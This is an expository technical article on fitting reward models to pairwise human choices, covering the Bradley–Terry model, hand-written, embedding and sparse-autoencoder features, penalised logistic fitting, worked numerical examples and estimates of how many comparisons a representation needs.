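# Learning reward models from pairwise human choices: how the input representation affects accuracy and data efficiency

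## Predicting a choice between two options: the problem and its terms

A pairwise comparison is a record of a person choosing one of two options, which might be chatbot answers, paintings, routes or gambles. The record includes the pair and the choice, but usually not the reason. A reward model is a function that gives each option a score. Its builder fits it to a collection of comparisons so that the chosen options score higher than the rejected ones, then uses it to predict new choices.

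The scores have several uses. Chatbot developers train a language model to write answers that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-n, in which the model writes n candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a similar training method for simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. People compared clips of one or two seconds, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip, for which a scoring rule is hard to write by hand. With images, the score can be the end product. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, turned experts' choices between Chinese paintings into marks from 1 to 5. Statisticians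 often want only to describe or rank items. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list studies of wine tasting, font selection, animal behaviour and university rankings.

### Why people compare instead of rating

People can make fewer errors when they compare two items than when they rate each one, even though ratings carry more information in principle. A rating between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison only two, and sorting the ratings recovers the comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to 100 crowdworkers each. Some workers gave a number for every item, and others picked the larger of two. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For distances between cities, the converted numbers put 46% of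 pairs in the wrong order, against 17% for direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. The error rates were nearly equal for advertising taglines (31% and 29%), where no right answer exists and "error" means disagreement between workers. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, with the largest difference in counting spelling mistakes, which took 144 seconds by comparison and 525 by rating.

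People do not seem to compare two things by first rating each, but that doesn't mean comparisons are always better than ratings. Each comparison still yields at most one bit, and in Shah and colleagues' theory, comparisons give better final estimates only when their noise is low enough. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

The painting study is a tighter test because the same 15 experts judged the same 150 paintings both by comparison and by rating. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. The comparisons ordered the paintings within a category, but did not show whether the best of them was any good or how it compared with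 a painting from another category. The team needed ratings for that, and used the ones on which the experts agreed most as anchors.

There is a more practical reason to use comparisons for chatbot answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity rarely determine one correct answer, and that people find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert reports in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that almost everyone in the field trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

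Pairwise comparison has its own biases, though. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges. When comparing two answers, the models tended to prefer assertive, long-winded and flattering ones, even though the prompt asked only whether an answer followed its instructions. Their absolute scores held steady. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people differ between the two formats in the same way.

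### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models use the one that bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry: the probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, and it follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve. With r(A) for the score of A,

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

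Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal the differences between scores but not their absolute level. The painting study used ratings to get the absolute level.

The formula also makes the odds for one pair depend on the odds for others. If the odds are 2 to 1 that people choose A over B, and 3 to 1 that they choose B over C, then the odds that they choose A over C must be 6 to 1. Real choices may not follow this rule. Lambert notes that preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. The formula also predicts that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in scores grows, but people misclick and lose attention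 even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were coin flips, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, but according to Hamilton and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already documented it in 1928, in work on chess. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model based on the normal distribution, which in practice usually gives very similar results. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry form from the axiom that the relative chances of choosing two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Arpad Elo's chess ratings belong to the same family of models.

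### Why one score per option is not enough

The 1952 model gives each option its own score, a free parameter estimated from the data. This works when the options form a fixed set and are compared many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. In the figures they cite, the site had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, with the average chatbot appearing in over 26,000 of them.

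For a reward model of chatbot answers, by contrast, each option is a single answer to a single prompt and typically appears in only one comparison. N answers then come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairings is known to require at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

Suppose someone chose A over B, and neither answer appears in any other comparison. Widening the gap between their scores always makes the observed choice more probable, so the best-fitting scores put A infinitely far above B. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition that rules this out. However the options are split into two groups, some option in the second group must have beaten some option in the first. A dataset of isolated pairs fails this condition. It also has no chain of comparisons linking A to an answer from another pair, so their scores have no common scale.

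Ranking larger groups of answers has limited benefit. According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model. That makes 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, but the top-ranked answer still wins every comparison it is in, and answers to different prompts are still never compared.

The remaining problem is that a new option has no score, and more data would not fix this. In best-of-n or language model training, the options that need scores are the ones nobody has compared yet.

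The way out is to compute the score from a description of the option. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, did this for subjective responses, with an example from food testing. In the form that Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* gives, an option's score is a weighted sum of its measured variables:

r(A) = β₁x₁(A) + β₂x₂(A) + … + βₛxₛ(A).

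The x's describe the option, and the β's are the unknown weights. Every comparison now helps estimate the same s weights, whichever options it contains, and a recipe that nobody has tasted can be scored from its list of ingredients. The R package BradleyTerry2 offers both versions. Its manual, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), calls the model with separate scores "unstructured" and the model with shared weights "structured".

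Later work kept the choice formula but changed how the score depends on the option. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that scored each moment of a clip, then added up the scores. For chatbots, developers usually take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and attach a small component that outputs the score as a single number. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses the same choice formula to learn rewards from people's choices between two stretches of behaviour.

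### One pair of answers, described three ways

The reward model receives each option as a list of numbers, called the option's representation or feature vector. A feature space is the set of all vectors that one way of describing options can produce. The head is the part of the reward model that turns a feature vector into a score. In Springall's model, the head is the weighted sum.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Answer A has 180 words, two headings and a list of five points. In answer B, the chatbot replies in 60 words of plain prose that it depends on what one means by a sandwich.

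Three hand-written features could describe each answer: its number of words, headings and list items. A becomes (180, 2, 5) and B becomes (60, 0, 0). If the head had weights of 0.005 per word, 0.1 per heading and 0.04 per list item (invented for this illustration), A's score would be higher by 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1, and the model would give A a 73% chance of winning. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used similar features (length, headers, bold text and lists) in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, but they also gave each chatbot its own score and used the features to separate out the effect of style. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for more between two short answers than between two long ones.

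A pretrained network, called an encoder, can describe each answer instead, and the feature vector it produces is called an embedding. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, to turn each answer into 2,048 numbers. Liu and colleagues list vector lengths for other language models, from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. No single number has a predefined meaning, but the vector as a whole may reflect that B hedges and A takes a side, which a count of words and headings can't. The head may be one weight per number or a small network. The head in *Reusing Embeddings* had fewer than 600,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about two billion in Gemma. The encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the head is trained, and fine-tuned if they are trained too.

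The third description is meant to keep the information in the embedding in a form that people can read. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a larger dictionary. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained such networks with dictionaries of 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. For each feature, a language model then read pairs in which the feature was strongly active and gave it a name, such as "uses Markdown-style formatting", "refuses user's request" or "expresses uncertainty". For the hot-dog pair, formatting might be +1.8 (more in A), uncertainty −1.1 (more in B), and refusal zero.

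Movva and colleagues departed from the definitions above by feeding their network the difference between the two answers' embeddings, so the features describe the pair. These features are enough to predict a choice, but they don't by themselves give either answer a score that could be used to compare it with a third answer.

### How good, and how soon

These descriptions leave out different information, and a head cannot recover what is missing. With the three hand-written features, a correct answer and a wrong one with the same length and layout get the same vector and therefore the same score, however many comparisons the builder collects. In the theory in *Rethinking Reward Modeling*, Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the true reward is some function of the embedding. Where that assumption fails, more data will not make the learned reward match the true one. One measure of a representation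 is therefore how accurate a reward model can become with ample data. Accuracy here means the share of comparisons not used in fitting for which the model scores the chosen option higher.

The other is how many comparisons it takes to reach that accuracy. A linear head must learn 3 weights with the first description of the hot-dog pair and 2,048 with the second. The richer description may well contain what people care about, but the head has to separate that from everything else the encoder recorded, and a few hundred choices may not be enough.

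A representation can do well on data efficiency and badly on accuracy, or the reverse. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues compared a small head on frozen Gemma 2B embeddings with a fine-tuned Gemma 2B. They used another reward model as a simulated annotator, which let them vary the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong choices from about 5% to about 45%. With few or very noisy comparisons, the frozen embeddings matched or beat the fine-tuned model. On harmlessness prompts, the two performed similarly throughout. On helpfulness prompts, the fine-tuned model gained more from additional and cleaner comparisons and ended up more accurate.

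## Fitting a reward model to pairwise choices

A linear head gives each feature one weight. To fit it, the builder encodes both options in every comparison and subtracts the rejected option's feature vector from the chosen one's. The builder then fits a logistic regression to these differences, with no intercept and a penalty on large weights, and chooses the penalty's strength using comparisons set aside for validation.

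### The log-likelihood and its gradient

In vector notation, the weighted sum is r(A) = β·x(A). The gap between two scores is then β·(x(A) − x(B)), so only the difference between the two vectors matters. Let dᵢ be the chosen option's vector minus the rejected one's in comparison i. The Bradley–Terry model gives the observed choice a probability of pᵢ = σ(β·dᵢ), and the log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

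ℓ(β) = Σᵢ log σ(β·dᵢ).

Fitting means finding the weights that make ℓ as large as possible. As Liu and colleagues point out, this is a logistic regression with feature differences as its inputs. Machine learning papers usually minimise −ℓ instead and call it the loss. The gradient, which is the direction in which ℓ rises fastest, is

∇ℓ(β) = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ.

Each comparison moves the weights along its difference vector, scaled by one minus the probability the model gave the observed choice. This factor is 0.05 for a choice predicted at 95% and 0.8 for one predicted at 20%. With a linear head, ℓ has no local maxima below the global maximum where an optimiser could get stuck.

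An intercept would add a constant bonus for whichever option comes first in the record. Without one, swapping the two options always turns a prediction of p into 1 − p. Many datasets list the chosen option first, which makes every label the same, so a regression with an intercept can fit the labels perfectly without using any feature. An intercept makes sense only if the record keeps the order in which the person saw the options and people tend to favour one position.

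### One comparison, one step

Suppose each answer has two features, its length in hundreds of words and its number of errors, and the current weights are (0.5, −1.0). Answer A has 400 words and one error, so its vector is (4, 1). Answer B has 100 words and no errors, so its vector is (1, 0). A scores 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, so the model predicts a 62% chance that a person chooses A.

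The person chooses A. The difference vector is (3, 1) and the factor is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so the gradient is (1.13, 0.38). A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.613, −0.962). A's lead is now 3 × 0.613 − 0.962 = 0.877, and the predicted probability of A rises to 0.71. If the person had chosen B, the factor would have been 0.62, and the larger step would have moved the weights to about (0.31, −1.06).

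The step slightly reduced the penalty for errors because A had one more error and won, although the person may dislike errors as much as ever. A single comparison can't show whether A won because of its length or for some other reason. Separating the effects of length and errors requires other comparisons, such as pairs with equal lengths and different numbers of errors.

Chess federations rate players with nearly the same rule. An Elo update adds a fixed multiple of (1 − p) to the winner's rating and subtracts the same amount from the loser's. This is the gradient step above with one free score per player. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, lists Elo as the online method for fitting such models, where comparisons arrive one at a time.

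### The penalty on the weights

Without a penalty, the best weights can be infinite. Take 1,000 comparisons between answers that an encoder describes with 2,048 numbers. With more features than comparisons, there are almost always weights that give every chosen answer a lead of exactly 1. Doubling those weights doubles every lead and raises the likelihood, and doubling them again raises it further. Shared weights have therefore not removed the problem of the isolated pair, whose best-fitting scores were infinitely far apart. The usual remedy is to maximise

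ℓ(β) − (λ/2)‖β‖²,

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This adds −λβ to the gradient, which shrinks every weight towards zero unless the comparisons keep pushing it away. If λ is too small, the head fits accidents of the sample. If it is too large, all predictions drift towards 50%. The builder fits the head at several values of λ, often spaced by factors of ten, and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood on the validation comparisons.

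The penalty depends on the units of the features. If the example measured length in single words, the weight of 0.5 would become 0.005, and the penalty would hardly touch it while still shrinking the weight on errors. Builders therefore usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first. (Many also subtract its mean, which makes no difference to a linear head because the mean cancels in the subtraction.)

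Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow these steps carefully in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, although they fitted their linear heads to scores from two other language models rather than to choices. Their smaller encoder produced 30,720 features per answer, and they had only 18,800 answers to train on. They computed the means and standard deviations on the training answers alone and reused them everywhere else. They tried two penalty strengths with three step sizes, and stopped training once the validation loss had not improved for 60 passes through the data. No question appeared in both the training and the validation data. A random split could have put answers to the same question in both, and the validation results would then have overestimated performance on new questions.

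### Deleting the error count

Suppose the builder never recorded errors. A's vector shrinks from (4, 1) to (4), and B's from (1, 0) to (1). The table shows the predictions for four pairs before and after this change, using the original weights.

| First answer | Second answer | Chance of choosing the first, both features | Chance of choosing the first, length only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 words, 1 error | 100 words, 0 errors | 62% | 82% |
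| 400 words, 0 errors | 400 words, 1 error | 73% | 50% |
| 400 words, 0 errors | 400 words, 5 errors | 99% | 50% |
| 400 words, 3 errors | 100 words, 0 errors | 18% | 82% |

The model can no longer distinguish two answers of the same length. Their difference vector is zero, so comparing them adds nothing to the gradient. The last row is arguably worse, because the model assigns a high probability to the wrong choice.

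Refitting changes only the weight on length. If every extra hundred words in the data came with exactly 0.3 errors, the new weight would be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the model would predict those choices as well as before. But it would fail on answers from a more careful writer, whose longer answers don't contain more errors.

### What comparisons cannot identify

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how any two answers compare, so comparisons can't determine that constant. The ambiguity is greater for chatbot answers because people nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt and still cancel. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a related point about whole domains, that comparisons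 support conclusions only about items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If people only compared poems with poems, their choices would not determine how a poem should score against a piece of code.

With a linear head, the same cancellation removes every feature that is equal in both options. Its entry in each difference vector is zero, so its weight stays at its initial value, or shrinks to zero under a penalty. Economists who model choices between products or routes face the same problem, and the chapter *Discrete choice models* separates variables that describe an alternative from those that describe only the situation in which someone chooses.

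A prompt feature can therefore matter only by changing the effect of a response feature. Let c be 1 if the prompt asks for code and 0 otherwise. The c term cancels on its own, but the product of c and length generally does not. If length is measured in hundreds of words and has a weight of 0.5, and the product has a weight of −0.7, an extra hundred words raises a general answer's score by 0.5 and lowers a coding answer's score by 0.2. When an encoder reads the prompt and answer together, its embedding may already contain such combinations. If the builder embeds them separately and joins the two vectors, the prompt vector cancels under a linear head.

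The undetermined offset does no harm in best-of-n, where all candidates answer one prompt, but it matters when someone uses the scores to filter a dataset with many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six published reward models to pick the top 30% of answers from a pool of 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each. They then subtracted from every score the model's average for twelve other answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it changed between 23% and 50% of the selected answers and lowered their mean helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores had evidently carried useful information about which prompts had good answers. This was true even of the three models trained on pairwise choices, although the pairwise loss does not require it.

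Within-prompt accuracy predicts this second ability poorly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained matched models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the models without this target were slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected across prompts were rated 0.118 points lower.

The size of the scores depends on an assumption about noise. If people chose more erratically and all the log-odds halved, every fitted weight would halve too, even if people's values stayed the same. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary from answer to answer and shows that comparisons then also leave the scale undetermined. Multiplying all scores and noise levels by the same positive number doesn't change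 the predicted choice probabilities. The method adds two absolute judgments per answer to fix the scale.

Habits of choosing are harder to deal with. In the worked example, log-odds of 0.5 in favour of A could come from a real lead of 0.5, or from a 1-point preference for B and a habit of picking the longer answer that adds 1.5 in favour of A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that for any set of scores, some set of default habits reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. More comparisons or a larger head would not show which explanation is right, but information about how carefully people read might.

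### Linear heads, small networks and boosted trees

A linear head can't represent a preference for medium-length answers unless the builder adds a feature such as squared length. A small neural network, which puts one or more nonlinear layers between the features and the score, can learn curved relationships and interactions between features from the data. The same network then has to score each option's vector separately before the loss takes the difference between the two scores. A network that takes both vectors at once might predict choices well but, as Sun and colleagues note, it would not provide a score for a single option.

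Boosted trees sum the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They capture nonlinear effects and interactions between features, and they need little tuning. Standard versions train on individually labeled rows rather than pairs, but some libraries, such as XGBoost, have ranking modes that fit trees to a pairwise logistic loss.

All of these train quickly on stored embeddings. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues trained boosted trees on 10,000 samples in 8 seconds and a three-layer network in 28 seconds, both on CPUs. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, took 4,755 seconds on a GPU.

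The evidence on which head predicts best is mixed. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several heads on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, using about 200,000 comparisons. On one benchmark, a linear head scored 71.2% and a two-layer head with the nonlinear function SiLU scored 76.5%. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. Zhang and colleagues recommend two layers, but differences of a few points may come from the training run rather than the shape of the head. A two-layer head with nothing nonlinear between the layers can represent only what a linear head can, yet it scored 90.0% on a second benchmark, compared with 87.1% for the linear head.

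*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found no clear gain from replacing a linear head with a neural network. The heads used a language model's frozen internal states to estimate how well the model would do on a problem, so the task involved no pairwise choices. The linear estimates had a correlation of 0.834 with the true values, compared with 0.754 to 0.814 for seven neural networks of different sizes. The best network had a slightly smaller average error, at 0.117 against 0.124 for the linear head. A linear head is a sensible starting point, and more complicated heads can be compared with it to see whether their extra settings improve the estimates.

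### When only the order matters

Real choices may violate the Bradley–Terry model, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it has been unclear what the fitted scores mean when they do. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling*, Sun and colleagues propose a weaker requirement than correct probabilities. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two options the same way as the true reward does. The spacing between its scores may differ from that of the true scores, but it still picks the same winner in best-of-n.

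Some uses of a reward model depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the form of RLHF that Liu and colleagues describe, training maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Doubling every score halves the relative weight of that penalty, so training produces a different language model even though the order of the answers stays the same.

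Researchers can observe people's choices but not the true order. Sun and colleagues assume that people are right more often when the true gap between two options is larger, and prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the choices must also mostly agree with the true order. Their guarantee requires agreement with more than 85% of the choices. If 30% of the choices are wrong, a model that ranked every pair correctly would agree with only 70% of them, so the guarantee doesn't apply to data this noisy.

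Ranking options correctly doesn't require Bradley–Terry, and Sun and colleagues propose using an ordinary classifier instead. Each comparison becomes two separate rows, one for the chosen option, labelled 1, and one for the rejected option, labelled 0. In the worked example, the rows would be (4, 1) with label 1 and (1, 0) with label 0. The rows don't record which options were paired. The classifier estimates the chance that an option beats a typical opponent, and the log-odds of that chance serve as the score. Any off-the-shelf classifier will do, including boosted trees. The drawback is that whatever two paired options have in common no longer cancels out.

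### What 12,000 simulated runs found

Sun and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier with the same network design and a boosted-tree classifier. All three took frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B as input. Six language models generated the answers to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The experiments also covered six levels of label noise, four training sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, three ways of pairing answers and five random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 runs.

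As in *Reusing Embeddings*, the labels came not from people but from another reward model, the "golden reward model", which simulated an annotator. It labelled a pair correctly with probability σ(β × the gap in golden scores), where β is now a single number for the annotator's reliability. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from about 38% to 5%. In the test, each fitted model picked the answer it scored highest out of 500 for a new prompt, and the golden model scored that answer.

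With 40,000 comparisons and fewer than about 10% wrong labels, the Bradley–Terry network did better. As the error rate increased, the classifiers' performance fell less, and at error rates around 30% they generally did better than the network. At that noise level, they also did better at all four training sizes. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the classifiers learn an option's average chance of winning, which varies less than its chance against each particular opponent and so is easier to learn from noisy labels.

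The result is surprising because the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, yet the classifiers still did better than the Bradley–Terry fit. This suggests that the difference came from how the networks trained, which may depend on the settings. The networks had about 2.6 million weights, and Sun and colleagues used one fixed configuration, noting that tuning would very likely improve the results. They didn't test a linear head with a tuned penalty, so the runs don't show whether it would have the same weakness. When labels are noisy, the classifier is worth trying alongside the Bradley–Terry fit.

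Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula allows these, and they would help to determine the offset between prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave unknown. At an error rate of about 30%, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked substantially better answers, for all three methods and both datasets. Learning the offset cannot alone explain this improvement, because the test compared answers within each prompt, where offsets cancel.

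The likely reason is that annotators label pairs of answers to different prompts more accurately. Two answers by one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on such pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the paper, includes a calculation for a case in which the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve. The share of correct labels depends on the curve's standard deviation multiplied by the annotator's reliability. If the square of that product is 1, 67.5% of labels are correct, and if it is 10, 84.3% are. Answers to different prompts differ more in score on average, because the language model answers some prompts better than others.

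Two artificial conditions support this explanation. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten for each prompt, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank. Randomly chosen answers had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked ones, so the difficult case may be typical.

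It is unclear whether this carries over to people. The golden model scores each answer separately, so comparing answers to different prompts is no harder than comparing answers to the same prompt. A person may find it much harder to choose between a good limerick and a correct answer about tax than between two limericks, and the added noise in their choices could cancel the gain.

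## Estimating how many comparisons a representation needs

Apart from the inconsistency of people's choices, a reward model's errors come from what the features leave out (approximation error) and from fitting the weights to too few comparisons (estimation error). *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total shortfall in log-likelihood is at most the approximation error plus a term for the randomness of the sample.

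*Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) used people's judgments of which of two political adverts was more negative and which of two faces looked older. Each advert was described by 162 numbers and each face by 75, taken from pretrained networks. Linear models on these features improved quickly and then levelled off. Models with a separately fitted score for each item improved more slowly but did not level off, so disagreement between annotators can't fully explain the linear models' plateau. The features lacked information that more comparisons would not have supplied.

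### How much one comparison narrows down the weights

The effect of a comparison on estimation error depends on which two options it contains. The Fisher information matrix adds up the contributions:

I(β) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Here dᵢ is again the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The outer product dᵢdᵢᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the jth entry of dᵢ times the kth. With many comparisons, the fitted weights scatter around the true ones with a covariance of about I⁻¹, which shrinks as the information I grows.

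In the earlier example with length and errors as features, the difference vector was (3, 1) and p was 0.62, so p(1 − p) is 0.235. The comparison contributes 2.12 for length, 0.24 for errors and 0.71 for the two together. The determinant of this 2-by-2 matrix is zero, so one comparison can't separate length from errors. Adding a pair with equal lengths and a difference of one error raises the determinant to 0.42.

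The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, for a pair predicted at 50%. At 99% it is only 0.0099, so it takes about 25 such comparisons to match one at 50% with the same difference vector. Collecting only pairs near 50% is still a poor strategy, because two answers may be evenly matched because they are nearly identical, in which case dᵢ is close to zero and the comparison contributes little. With a single feature whose weight is 1, a comparison contributes 0.20 at a difference of 1, 0.44 at 2.4, and 0.17 at 5. The most useful pair in this case is one where the better option wins about 92% of the time.

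Choices near 50% can also mean that people weren't reading carefully. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models inattention as shrinking the score gap that people respond to. For small gaps, the information in a comparison grows with the square of attention, so at half the attention it takes about four comparisons to learn as much as from one careful comparison.

### Ten features and 2,048 features

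The same matrix gives a simple estimate of what it costs to learn d weights from n comparisons. (From here on, d without a subscript is the number of features.) The measure is the average log loss, −log p, on new comparisons. Always predicting 50% costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Close to the true weights β, errors in the fitted weights β̂ raise the log loss by about

½ (β̂ − β)ᵀ (I/n) (β̂ − β).

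Since β̂ has covariance I⁻¹, the average of this expression is ½ · trace(I · I⁻¹)/n, which is d/(2n) regardless of the details of the pairs. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) gives the full classical result that 2n times the excess log loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d.

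With 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, error in the estimated weights adds 10/2,000 = 0.005 nats to the log loss. If the better option wins 70% of the time in every pair, a perfect model has a log loss of 0.61, which is 0.08 lower than random guessing. The added loss is about 6% of that improvement.

With 2,048 features, the formula gives 1.02 nats, which is worse than guessing, but it no longer applies because it assumes that n is much larger than d. As the previous section explained, an unpenalised fit to 1,000 comparisons memorises them. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that if the choices are coin flips, this stops at about two comparisons per feature, or 4,096 here. Real data need more comparisons because, as Chardon and colleagues explain, predictable choices make a perfect split of the training data more likely.

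| Features | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 2,048 | no finite fit | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Even with 10,000 comparisons, the raw 2,048 numbers would cost more than the 0.08 nats available in the 70% example.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons a richer description needs before it predicts better than a simpler one. As an invented example, suppose 10 hand-written features leave an approximation error of 0.05 nats and 200 embedding features leave 0.01. The total errors are 0.05 + 10/(2n) and 0.01 + 200/(2n), which are equal at n = 2,375. The embedding predicts better only with more comparisons than that. This estimate is only for planning, partly because d/(2n) is exact only for a model that can represent the true choice probabilities. Once there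 are data, a measured learning curve should replace it.

Errors in a reward model's scores can affect accuracy less than log loss. The model misranks a pair only if its error in the score difference is larger than the true gap and has the opposite sign. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) accordingly relates the number of comparisons needed for a correct order to the size of the gaps and to how well the comparisons connect the options.

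### Why a long embedding can behave like a short one

The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of independent directions in which the options differ. If answers differed only within 60 directions of a 2,048-number embedding, a linear head would have 60 weights to learn. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows this with a lower bound on the error that depends on the rank of the matrix of feature differences instead of the nominal dimension.

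Embeddings rarely fit that pattern exactly, but they often vary a lot in some directions and very little in most. The squared penalty from the previous section then reduces the effective number of features. If the comparisons carry information s about one direction (an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix) and the penalty has strength λ, that direction counts as roughly s/(s + λ) of a feature. Suppose that, with 10,000 comparisons, 50 directions have s = 100λ and the other 1,998 have s = 0.01λ. The total is then about 69 features instead of 2,048, and the estimated excess loss falls from 0.10 nats to 0.0035. However, the penalty also shrinks the weights in the weak directions to about 1% of their unpenalised size, so the model mostly loses any preference that depends on those directions.

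Principal component analysis is a cruder way to make the same trade-off. It finds the directions in which the options vary most, and the builder keeps the top 50 or 100 and discards the rest. Bergström and colleagues did this with all their embeddings, mainly to save computation. The method does not use the choices, so it can discard a direction that varies little but that people care about, such as whether a date is correct. For chatbot answers, it probably makes sense to compute the components from differences between answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the top components may mostly describe the prompt's topic, which largely cancels when one answer's embedding is subtracted from the other's.

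An L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, sets many of them to exactly zero, so it suits cases where only a few features matter. If only k of the d features matter, Yao and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is of order k·log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. With 20 relevant features out of 2,048, the numerator falls from 2,048 to about 93, ignoring constants. The L1 penalty nearly reaches this rate under a condition on the feature differences, but without that condition their guarantee is much weaker, of order √(k·log(d)/n).

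Yao and colleagues give the example of a phone buyer who considers only price, camera and interface. Relying on a few features is plausible when each feature has a meaning, but the individual numbers in an embedding have none, so there is less reason to expect 20 of them to capture a preference. However, they also report better accuracy on chatbot data.

### What the theory gives for neural heads

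A linear head's estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n, whatever the number of features. Neural heads can represent many more functions, and their guarantees are much weaker. Sun and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, the error in a neural head's predicted probabilities shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−m/(m + d)), with m = (1 + a)s.

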